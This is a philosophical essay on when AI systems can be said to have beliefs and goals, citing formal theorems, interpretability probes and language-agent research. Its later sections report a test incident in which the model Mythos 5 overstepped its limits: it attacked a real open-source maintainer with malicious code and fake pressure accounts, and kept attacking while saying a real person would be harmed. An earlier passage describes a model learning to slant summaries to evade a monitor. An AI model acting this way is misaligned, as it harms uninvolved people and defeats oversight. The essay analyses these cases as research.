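McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only what a system does, not its internal states. They take an *as-if approach*, examining what it means to treat something as an agent without taking a position on whether true agents need anything more. They describe a system by its policy π, which gives the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs and outputs. They pair this policy with a *teleo-environment* ε, an imagined environment that receives the system's outputs and sends it inputs. At each step, ε also produces a signal that the system doesn't see, either ⊤ for success or ⊥ for no success. We may attribute ε to the system if no other policy would have a higher probability of at least one success in ε. In that case, ε represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and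 what it wants.

This definition makes it hard to separate the belief from the goal. Suppose the scheduling agent needs one room for a client. It has sent a request that goes through 90 per cent of the time, and it has received no reply. It can send one more message, choosing between one that secures a room only if the first request went through and one that secures a room only if the first request failed. It should choose the second, because if the first request went through, it already has the room it needs. So it acts as if it were certain that the first request had failed.

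McGregor and colleagues prove that we may always update the attributed beliefs in this way, by applying Bayes's rule and also assuming that the agent has not yet succeeded. They call this *value-laden filtering*. But we could instead say that the agent is 90 per cent sure that it has succeeded and doesn't care about succeeding twice. We would then be treating it as 10 per cent sure that it has failed, instead of 100 per cent, although it sends the same message.

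Every system has some interpretation of this kind. If success is impossible in ε, for example, no policy does better than any other, so we may attribute ε to anything. One might hope to exclude such cases by requiring that the system's policy be the *only* optimal one. The sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which the slightest departure from it destroys all chance of success. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that must do equally well. (Limited memory changes this. A driver who has to take the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first does best by turning off at random.)

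A lectern therefore passes the test, since we can say it believes that it must stay exactly where it is or fail. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others, and that they have no way to say which permissible attributions are better. The framework also can't distinguish believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar from believing that the number of biscuits squared is 49. Stalnaker had the same difficulty with mathematics.

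### Why simplicity doesn't settle the goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that preferring the simplest interpretation can't alone guarantee what McCarthy expected, which was that two radically different but equally good ascriptions would hardly ever occur in practice. The paper addresses a practical problem in AI. Engineers would like a system to learn what people want by watching them, but people make systematic mistakes, so the system has to work out both their preferences and how well they pursue them.

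In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person has a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each state, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. We observe only the policy π, and any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π explains it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know the policy and the environment perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help us choose between pairs. Every possible reward function is part of such a pair, because one possible planner returns π for any reward function.

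If we apply this to the scheduling agent, we can say that it dislikes clashes and plans well. We can also say that it likes clashes and always does the worst thing by its own standards, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, since (−p)(−R) = p(R). In a third description, it is indifferent to everything and disposed to act this way regardless. In a fourth, it has no foresight and gets a reward for doing exactly what it does.

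Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. In any reasonable programming language, two minus signs add very little to that length, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The last two descriptions are among the simplest, since they contain little beyond the policy itself. The description we would endorse for a human being is probably longer, because it would have to record, for example, how much a shopper's willingness to pay depends on an irrelevant number she has just read. The claim about human beings is a conjecture, but the proof about the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

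The agent in the table, which likes clashes and plans badly, is irrational, so we can exclude it by assuming that the agent is at least roughly rational, as McCarthy's criteria require. But the agent that distrusts the calendar is perfectly rational given its beliefs, so to exclude it we have to know something about what it believes.

Researchers usually proceed by assuming part of the answer. In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, they assume that the subject is rational or nearly so and has accurate beliefs. Even then, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour in one environment doesn't identify the reward completely. Let s be the current state, s′ the next one and β the weight given to the next step's rewards. For any function Φ of the state, we can replace r(s, a) with

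r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E is the expected value, without changing what the agent does. In effect, we promise it a bonus for entering a state and take the bonus away when it leaves.

Alternatively, one can assume the goal and infer the beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that did this for professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and used the directions of the serves to infer how likely the server thought each direction was to win it. With an AI system we often know neither its beliefs nor its goals, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that this leaves attributions very underdetermined.

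Behaviour can still refute an attribution. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a test for whether an agent acts on the beliefs it reports. If it does, learning the truth shouldn't help us predict its action once we know the reported belief. Suppose an agent reports being 70 per cent sure that the room is taken in a hundred cases, but moves the meeting mainly in those where the room really is taken. It must be using information that its reports leave out, so it isn't acting on the beliefs it reports, whatever goal we attribute to it. However, this test wouldn't separate the two interpretations in the table, because their beliefs always add up to 100 per cent and we can work out either one from the other.

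### Recovering a model from an agent that succeeds

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also take goals as given, but they ask what an agent must have learned about the real world to achieve many of them. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions and follows a deterministic policy, which selects an action for each history and goal.

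Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth* is the largest number of subgoals in any one sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1, we can compute from the policy alone an estimate P̂ with

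|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

They obtain the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose the booking system accepts 90 per cent of the scheduling agent's requests. The agent must press button L or button R before making ten requests. It meets the goal if it presses L and at most k requests are accepted, or if it presses R and more than k are accepted. When k is 8, R has a 74 per cent chance of success, and when k is 9, L has a 65 per cent chance. An optimal agent therefore switches from R to L as k goes from 8 to 9, which shows that its policy reflects an acceptance rate of about 90 per cent. With goals of depth 101, the formula limits the error to about 4 percentage points for an optimal agent, and to 6 for one with a failure rate of a half.

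The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only have to get the next step right. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as it does in the formula.

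*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and don't see the whole state, provided that their failure rate is below a half. Because the goals concern the actual states, an agent that can't tell those states apart may achieve a goal without knowing it.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average and proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs something like beliefs in its memory. For example, one series of calendar readings might make it 90 per cent likely that the room is taken, and another 10 per cent likely. If the agent's memory were the same after both, it would bet the same way after both, and on average its chance of winning would fall 44 per cent short of the best possible. To do better, its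 memory must differ after the two series. Nayebi adds that an agent need not draw a distinction that no task tests. The scheduling agent can do its job perfectly without distinguishing a meeting from a cleaner's visit if nobody ever asks it to.

These theorems give a clear sense in which a competent agent must carry information about its world. But they are about what we can extract from a policy, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the extracted model or knows what it contains. The theorems also recover the true probabilities, whereas a belief may be false. To recover the agent's own view, the researchers suggest assuming that it acts almost optimally according to its own model, which may be wrong. The same method then recovers that model.

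They also do not make the goal unnecessary. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, nobody can infer both an agent's goal and its model from its behaviour without further assumptions. Someone could say that the button-pressing agent wants to fail every task and has exactly the false beliefs that make it succeed. That description is absurd, but the theorem assumes that it is false rather than proving it.

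### What the interpreter chooses

None of these definitions requires recognising the system as a thinker. A theorist can calculate what a robot believes without asking it for reasons or treating its mistakes as anything more than low scores. The definitions do assume that the system is rational, at least within its limits, so they fit the weak form of the treatment claim. They also don't require anyone to carry out the interpretation, because whether a suitable map ψ exists is a mathematical fact about the machine.

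But the existence of a map can't be enough for a system to have a belief. If it were, the scheduling agent would be both 90 per cent confident and only 10 per cent confident that the room is taken. Brandom's regress starts again if we say that the agent has each belief only relative to an interpretation, and that its actual beliefs are the ones some interpreter has chosen, because the interpreter needs beliefs in order to choose.

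A better solution is to add facts about the agent's surroundings. The calendar in the office is right 90 per cent of the time, and if we require the model to match that accuracy, the second interpretation fails. This solution is close to Stalnaker's proposal and does not require a community. However, it makes agents with badly mistaken models harder to describe, which is why Biehl and Virgo left the surroundings out.

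The lesson of the interpreter's choice therefore depends on which facts we allow. If we may use only behaviour, or only the machine's internal workings, the choice supports something stronger than the dependence claim. The two interpretations in the table contradict each other about whether the room is probably taken, whereas the office manager and the maintenance engineer differed mainly over which possibilities to consider. If we may also use facts about the surroundings and assume some rationality, we can rule out most of the contradictory interpretations. The interpreter can still choose such things as the bonus function Φ and distinctions that no task tests, and the dependence claim describes this remaining choice well.

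Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes only because they share *normative assumptions*, which they can't have learned from observation alone. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so an attributor's culture may influence which goals she attributes as well as which words she uses. A defender of the community claim might therefore object that assuming rationality already involves a community. But the assumptions are the attributor's, like those of the sailors who watched Crusoe, and the system she describes doesn't have to share them. A solitary Martian could also be born with such assumptions.

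The mathematics also leaves open whether a system's goal is its own. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) let an observer choose a *good set* of states that the system ought to stay in, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that if the system can stay in the good set indefinitely from some starting point, the observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though these beliefs may be trivial. The theorem applies regardless of where the good set comes from. It might be a designer's specification for a robot, in which case the goal is plainly the designer's, or it might represent a hypothesis about how an animal species evolved, in which case nobody set the goal.

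## Whether language models meet the tests of prediction, representation and action, 2022 to 2026

The theorems about capable agents concern systems that act, whereas in 2022 most language models only continued text. Murray Shanahan, who studies artificial intelligence, warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) against saying too readily that such a model knows or believes something. If we ask it who first walked on the moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong", we have in effect asked which words are likely to come next in text like its training data. Shanahan accepted the intentional stance as a convenience, but he objected that the bare model couldn't compare its words with the world, and so couldn't change its mind when it turned out to be wrong, as we expect a believer to. He thought that talk of beliefs would fit better for a model built into a system that could perceive and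 act.

Engineers soon connected language models to tools. A scheduling agent may be built on a language model, but it also reads the calendar, moves a meeting, and moves it again if the new room turns out to be full. The model still predicts words, but knowing this helps us little in predicting what the agent will do, just as knowing that a chess computer is a set of circuits helps us little in predicting its next move. Once a model acts through tools, we can check the beliefs we attribute to it against what it does as well as what it writes.

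### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that even a model that only produces text may be hard to explain without attributing attitudes to it. They begin with the opposite view, which they call *bibliotechnism*. On this view, a language model passes on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so its text can have meaning only derivatively. A photocopied page, for example, refers to Shakespeare because a causal chain links it to an author who wrote his name.

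Language models also write new sentences, and Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain these. Suppose a program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps the name for another from its data. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", is false but meaningful, because both the words and the structure come from people. If a program that picked single words at random produced the same sentence by luck, the sentence would be meaningless. Language models resemble the first program, since they write intelligible text because people trained them on intelligible text, and would write gibberish if trained on gibberish.

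Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe a historical figure of its choice under a new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody had ever called him that, it can't have inherited its reference from the training data. In a stronger example, a model could draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe it using those names. The named parts would not have existed until the model drew them.

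The names might instead get their reference from human intentions at some other stage. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- *The people who rated the model's answers during training.* But models without this training can probably do the task too.
- *The model's makers.* But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's copy produced meaningful text.
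- *The user who asked for the name.* But a random process might happen to produce the same request.
- *The reader.* They find this the most promising, but it is too generous. If a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog's croak still wouldn't be a word.

If the model has beliefs and intentions, it can intend the name to stand for Robespierre, which resolves the puzzle. Interpretationists have a separate reason to attribute beliefs and intentions to it. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, its tractability (how easily we can derive predictions from it) and its power (the range of circumstances in which it yields predictions). "The apple wants to fall" is tractable but has no power, like the lectern's wish to stay put. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA may have fooled people, but a table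 of stock replies explains its behaviour better, including its mistakes. When a language model solves a word problem, however, "it predicts the next word" is accurate but is almost no help in predicting the answer.

The argument from names is weaker than the argument from prediction. Human languages have a convention that a new name introduced with a description stands for whatever fits the description. A bibliotechnist could say that models have inherited this convention, which would cover the parts of a new picture as well as Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that only an agent can introduce a name, but the example was supposed to help us decide whether the model is an agent. The argument from prediction doesn't depend on names, but it does depend on interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald explore without asking everyone to accept it.

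### Beliefs in a file

*AI Wellbeing* considers *language agents*, programs that engineers have already built to resemble believers. Each consists of a language model and a surrounding program that records what the agent has observed, planned and wanted. In 2023, Park and colleagues put several in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. The program saved everything the agent observed to a file as English sentences, and the model rated these for importance, drew general conclusions from them and planned the agent's day. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went round the whole town inviting people, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into the plan.

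*AI Wellbeing* argues that, on Stalnaker's definitions, the natural candidate for one of this agent's beliefs is a sentence in its file, because having that sentence there disposes the agent to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if the sentence were true. Likewise, the natural candidate for a desire is a sentence beginning "You desire that". Interpretationists reach the same result from the agent's behaviour, since the goal of holding a party is what connects its many conversations that day. Bennett asked for a similar unity in explanations of animals looking for food.

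Language agents are less likely to count as having beliefs and desires on theories that mention consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel proposed in 2002 that believing something involves dispositions to have certain conscious experiences as well as dispositions to act and reason. If language agents aren't conscious, they have only the dispositions to act and reason, which makes them borderline believers on his theory. Another theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an agent without feelings would have no desires. *AI Wellbeing* replies that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. It concludes that almost all the theories it considers allow language agents to have beliefs and desires.

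Schwitzgebel has since called his approach *superficialism*. On this view, whether something believes that the room is taken depends on how it would act, reason and react, and the machinery that produces these dispositions doesn't matter in itself. He expects people to start saying that robots believe things when the robots have enough of these dispositions and it is useful to talk this way, even if experts still disagree about consciousness. Superficialism also allows for cases in which a system has many of the dispositions but lacks many others, so that neither "it believes this" nor "it doesn't" would be right.

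On Stalnaker's account, whether a sentence in a file is a belief depends on what the sentence does. If a man's diary records that he owes his sister money but he never opens it, the entry isn't his belief. If we change "the party is at five" to "the party is at six" in an agent's file and the agent turns up an hour later, the sentence works as a belief would. An agent that still turns up at five was relying on something else. The sentence gets its meaning from how people use English, so passing this test doesn't show that its content is original.

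### A board inside the model

Without such a file, one has to look for beliefs inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask first whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and then whether the models have stable dispositions to act. They think the answer to the first question is yes and the second is still open.

Their main example of representation is a small model called Othello-GPT. Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained the model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board, and it learned to continue the lists with legal moves. To find out how, they trained a *probe*, a second and much simpler network, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the model's *activations* alone.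 Activations are the numbers a model produces while processing its input. The probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of the squares. There are too many possible games for the model to have memorised them, so it seems to have been keeping track of the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein compare such findings with five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

- The states carry information about the world.
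- They help to cause what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in familiar ways.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent, as when a model's states for colours stand in the same relations as the colours.
- They arose through some process of selection, which in this case is training.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five tests of representation. For Stalnaker, this would be only half of what belief requires, because the states that represent the world must also serve desires. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they may be, but Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence inconclusive.

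### What a probe leaves open

Researchers have also used probes to look for belief directly. They feed a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", label them true or false, and train a probe to recover the labels from the model's activations. If the probe also works on new sentences, the model seems to represent the difference between true and false sentences. Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* why this doesn't yet show that the model has beliefs.

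Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, on which a state is a belief only if states of its kind are mostly true where we would expect them to be, fit together, occur across many subjects and guide what the system does. Some early probes failed on sentences containing "not" because researchers had trained them only on affirmative sentences. Later probes did better, but it is still hard to say what they detect. Most true sentences in a set of examples are also widely believed by experts, so a probe meant to detect truth might detect expert agreement instead. Even with Othello, results depend on how the researcher classifies the features of the game. This is an instance of the dependence claim, since the researcher's own concepts affect which content she finds.

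Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a probe can't distinguish believing something from *accepting* it. To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do. An office manager who thinks room 4B is probably free may still treat it as taken when an important client is coming, because a double booking would be embarrassing. On an ordinary Tuesday he would treat the room as free. His belief is the same on both days and would change only with new evidence, but what he accepts changes with the stakes. Both states guide action, fit with his other attitudes and can occur in many areas of life, so both could pass the four tests. To tell them apart, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence one at a time and see what he does.

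A probe of the scheduling agent might likewise find a state that is active whenever the agent avoids a room, but that alone wouldn't tell us whether the agent thinks the room is taken or is being careful. This is a good argument against attributing beliefs from activations alone, but probes could still help, because a researcher could watch the same state while varying the stakes. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine internal methods with tests of behaviour across many situations.

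But behaviour is also easy to misread. Dennett warned that an animal's apparent deception may be only a learned habit, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests a way to tell. A dog might whine as if it needed to relieve itself, then play in the garden instead. If it keeps whining on later days when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably like this dog. A harder example is a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been trying to fool the monitor, or it may just have learned a habit of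 describing those applicants harshly.

Two more difficulties are specific to language models. A model that researchers have asked to play a liar may be deceiving somebody or only playing the part. And when a model contradicts what it said in another conversation, the prompt may have led it to lie or changed what it believes. The paper recommends making small changes to the prompt that are designed to alter the model's beliefs, and seeing how its actions change.

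*Believe It or Not* (Slocum and colleagues, 2025) tests how deeply models hold false facts that researchers have implanted. The first test was whether the model used the fact in questions several steps removed from it. A model that took a bridge to be twice its true length, for example, should also give a longer time for walking across it. The second was whether the model kept to the fact when challenged or asked to check its own reasoning. The third was whether probes gave similar results for the fact and for things the model had learned in the ordinary way. Neither stating the fact in a prompt nor directly editing the model's internal numbers implanted it deeply. Training the model on many invented documents written as if the fact were true often did, although facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world tended to remain fragile and to give probe results unlike those for ordinary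 knowledge.

These results suggest that some answers to "does the model believe it?" are better than others, and that we can identify the better ones without settling what belief is. A claim that passes all three tests guides many kinds of answer, as a belief would. Stalnaker could also explain why it counts as a false belief. If the documents had been honest, the model would have entered that state only if the claim were true.

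### Generalised attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers try to identify a system's propositional attitudes and log them as they change. Because some may object that the system has no beliefs, since it isn't conscious or lacks some other necessary feature, he speaks of *generalised propositional attitudes*. These have propositional contents and function much as beliefs and desires do, whether or not they deserve those names. An engineer who wants to know why a scheduling agent cancelled a meeting can therefore look for its generalised belief about the room without deciding whether it is a real belief.

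Stalnaker made the same move when he offered to call his Martians' states "schmeliefs". It is sensible because it removes an argument about a word. But it doesn't settle which content the engineer should write in the log, because the agent that distrusts the calendar and wants a clash would also have generalised attitudes. Friedman and Duede's distinction remains, as one between generalised belief and generalised acceptance. The proposal also doesn't refute the community claim, since defenders of that claim can still say that the log records only derived content.

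### The model that kept attacking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The model had access to the real internet during the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attack did no real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model did things outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

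In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this explained the attack. During long tasks, a program replaces the model's record of its work with a summary, and the model continues from that. They took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran nine versions, from no clarifications to all 16, 25 times each in a simulation that couldn't reach any real people. They also gave the model the same summaries and asked it questions.

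After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued with the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

Five other models often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that a real person would be harmed. But the size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic. Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 never attacked, though this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

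What did Mythos 5 believe about the maintainer? Two descriptions suggest themselves, and the table compares them with the main findings.

| Finding | It believes that he is simulated, and avoids harming real people | It believes that he is real, and puts the task first |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks as often with 16 clarifications as with none. | Surprising, since the evidence should have changed its belief | Expected |
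| When asked, it says that a real person would come to harm. | Surprising | Expected |
| While attacking, it often reasons that he is simulated. | Expected | Surprising |

Someone following Dennett would start with the beliefs the model ought to have. Given 16 clarifications, it ought to believe that the maintainer is real. To predict the attack, she must then suppose that it wants the data more than it wants to avoid harming strangers. The model's remarks about simulated people count against this, but she can set them aside because in many runs it attacked without considering real harm at all. Her description also fits Mythos 5's behaviour in 100 other simulated exercises, which Järviniemi and colleagues ran on eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Its reasoning more often stated that the internet services it was using were real than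 that they were simulated. When it held back, its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, whereas several other models' stated reasons were that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

She does have to add something to explain why "DO NOT ATTACK" worked so much better than the clarifications. Perhaps the model has a further desire, to obey explicit prohibitions, that outweighs its concern for a stranger's interests. She would want to test for that desire, for example by forbidding something harmless.

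Stalnaker's account gives much the same result for different reasons. When the notes in the summary are honest, they put the model into a certain state only if the maintainer is real, so the state indicates that he is. The state also guides some of what the model does, because its answers changed as the clarifications accumulated. If the model wants to answer correctly, saying that a real person would be harmed satisfies that desire only if there is a real person. So the model believes that there is one. The attack shows that the model isn't disposed to protect him, so on Stalnaker's definition it has no effective desire to. It doesn't show that the model also believes he isn't real, because attacking gets the data whether or not he is.

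On a more charitable reading, the model has two sets of beliefs, one that guides its answers and another that guides its work. Stalnaker allowed that someone may fail to put two beliefs together, and some of the evidence supports this reading. In the runs with 16 clarifications, the researchers interrupted Mythos 5 after each turn, and it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated as its task went on. It also gave bad reasons, all of which supported this conclusion. It often noted that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such files, and it sometimes cited the clock's date of 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suggest that training may have favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no access to the details of its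 training, so this remains a hypothesis.

Schwitzgebel's approach suits this part of the evidence, because a model that says the maintainer is real and twenty turns later says he is simulated, while doing the same thing throughout, has only some of the dispositions of somebody who believes either. But the charitable reading, that the model attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, does little to excuse the attack. If that reading were right, good evidence that he was real should have prevented the attack, but 16 pieces of such evidence made no difference.

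The experiment may have missed a slight reluctance in Mythos 5, because the model attacked so consistently even without clarifications. Asking about harm also draws attention to harm, so the model may have reached its answer only because it was asked. This second limitation matters less than it seems to. A driver who has passed three signs warning of ice, and says when asked that the road is icy, believed it before the question, even if he was thinking about something else.

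### Whose belief was it?

The sentence "Mythos 5 believed that the maintainer was real" leaves open what the believer is. There are at least three candidates: the model's *weights* (the numbers fixed by training), a single conversation or run, and the character the model plays. Goldstein and Levinstein write interchangeably about language models and the chatbots that companies build on them, but they suggest that questions about representation are primarily about the model and questions about action are primarily about the chatbot.

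The weights can reasonably be said to hold general knowledge, such as that Paris is in France or that bookings are usually genuine. But they can't be the believer when the belief is that room 4B is taken this morning, because thousands of conversations may use the same weights at once, and the room may be taken in one and free in another. Likewise, the clarifications about the maintainer were in the summary, not in the weights of Mythos 5.

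A single run is a better candidate for holding such beliefs, because it includes the text so far and whatever notes the program has kept. Chalmers favours a candidate of roughly this kind in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). In the AISI case, however, Mythos 5 said in one run that the attack would do harm and carried it out in another, and the two runs were separate continuations of the same summary. If each run is a believer, it seems, strangely, that one told the truth, the other attacked somebody, and neither was inconsistent.

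This is too generous to the model, because the two runs had the same weights and the same text until the researchers either asked their question or let the task continue. Whatever was there at that point was disposed to say "this would harm a real person" if asked, and to attack if left to continue. On a theory like Stalnaker's, on which beliefs and desires are dispositions, one thing had both dispositions at the same time, and what happened after the runs divided only revealed them.

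When a model is playing a part, the character is the most tempting candidate for having the beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes the default character of most models as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but the same weights can play a swindler. If the swindler tells another character in a story that a worthless ring is gold, the swindler lies, though there may be no actual deception. We can predict much of what the model will write by asking what the swindler believes. But we predict the next scene of a play in the same way, and the beliefs of a character in a play have only derived content. Tool use makes it harder to dismiss what a model does as fiction, because a model that sends malicious code to a stranger while playing a participant in an exercise has still sent it.

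None of the three is right for every attribution. When the office manager says that the scheduling agent believes 4B is taken, he means the whole arrangement of model, instructions, notes and calendar. If the firm replaces the model with a newer one but keeps the notes, the agent will still keep meetings out of 4B, and the manager can truly say that it still believes the room is taken. The agent loses that belief if the firm wipes the notes and the calendar no longer shows the booking, even though the model is the same.

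With desires it may be the other way round. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record with several models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. The notes about the maintainer were the same in each replay, but the weights differed between models. So if we say that Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was real and attacked him anyway, the knowledge was specific to that run and its notes, while the willingness to attack came largely from the weights and would carry over to other runs.

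## Whether language models take part in giving and asking for reasons, 2023 to 2026

We can say that Mythos 5 knew a programmer was real, and use this to predict what it will do, without holding the model to anything it said. Brandom would regard such knowledge as no more the model's own than a chess computer's wish to protect its rook. For a language model to have content of its own, he would require it to take part in scorekeeping, which means that it would have to:

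- undertake commitments by making claims;
- defend its claims, or withdraw them, when somebody challenges it;
- answer later for what it said;
- attribute commitments to others, including ones it doesn't share.

A chatbot that apologises and changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" seems to take some part in giving and asking for reasons. Philosophers who have applied Brandom's theory to language models disagree about whether it really does, and others doubt that the chatbot has said anything at all.

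### Do a model's words mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that chatbots produce only meaningless strings of letters. They hold that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, which language models lack. If they are right, a chatbot's output can't commit anyone to anything.

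In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, not her listeners' interpretation. Another example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. If a model without intentions wrote this, nothing would settle which reading was right, and on their view the model would have asserted nothing. They extend this to words in general, arguing that a speaker's intentions also settle which variety of a language she is speaking. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about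 footwear in Canadian English.

Lederman and Mahowald would answer by crediting the model with intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's words don't need intentions behind them to be meaningful, because the social conventions behind human language already give its sentences their ordinary meanings. They point out that we couldn't accuse a chatbot of inventing a source unless its words could also refer to real ones. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, adds that a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without elaborate intentions about her listener's beliefs, and that a passer-by can learn about the weather from an absent-mindedly scribbled note that says "It's raining".

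These replies seem right. The sentence about the glasses doesn't settle who was wearing them, but on every reading somebody was wearing red glasses, so it isn't meaningless. The case of the bat is harder, but we can explain it without making intention fundamental. If Sita's friends asked what she meant, she would defend the claim that there was an animal in the window, so they should hold her to that claim.

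However, words can be meaningful without having original content, just as the coloured block in the office calendar is. Leighton compares a model's outputs to maps and inscriptions, and Stone and Stojnić leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything by what it writes.

### Undertaking a commitment

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than its rivals do. The theory explains meaning by inference and by norms among speakers, so one can apply it to a model without deciding whether the model has a mind. Models learn from text which sentences support or exclude which others, and people then train them to give answers that people approve of. Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for models. That proposal fits Brandom's theory less well, because his scorekeepers distinguish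 what everyone agrees on from what is true.

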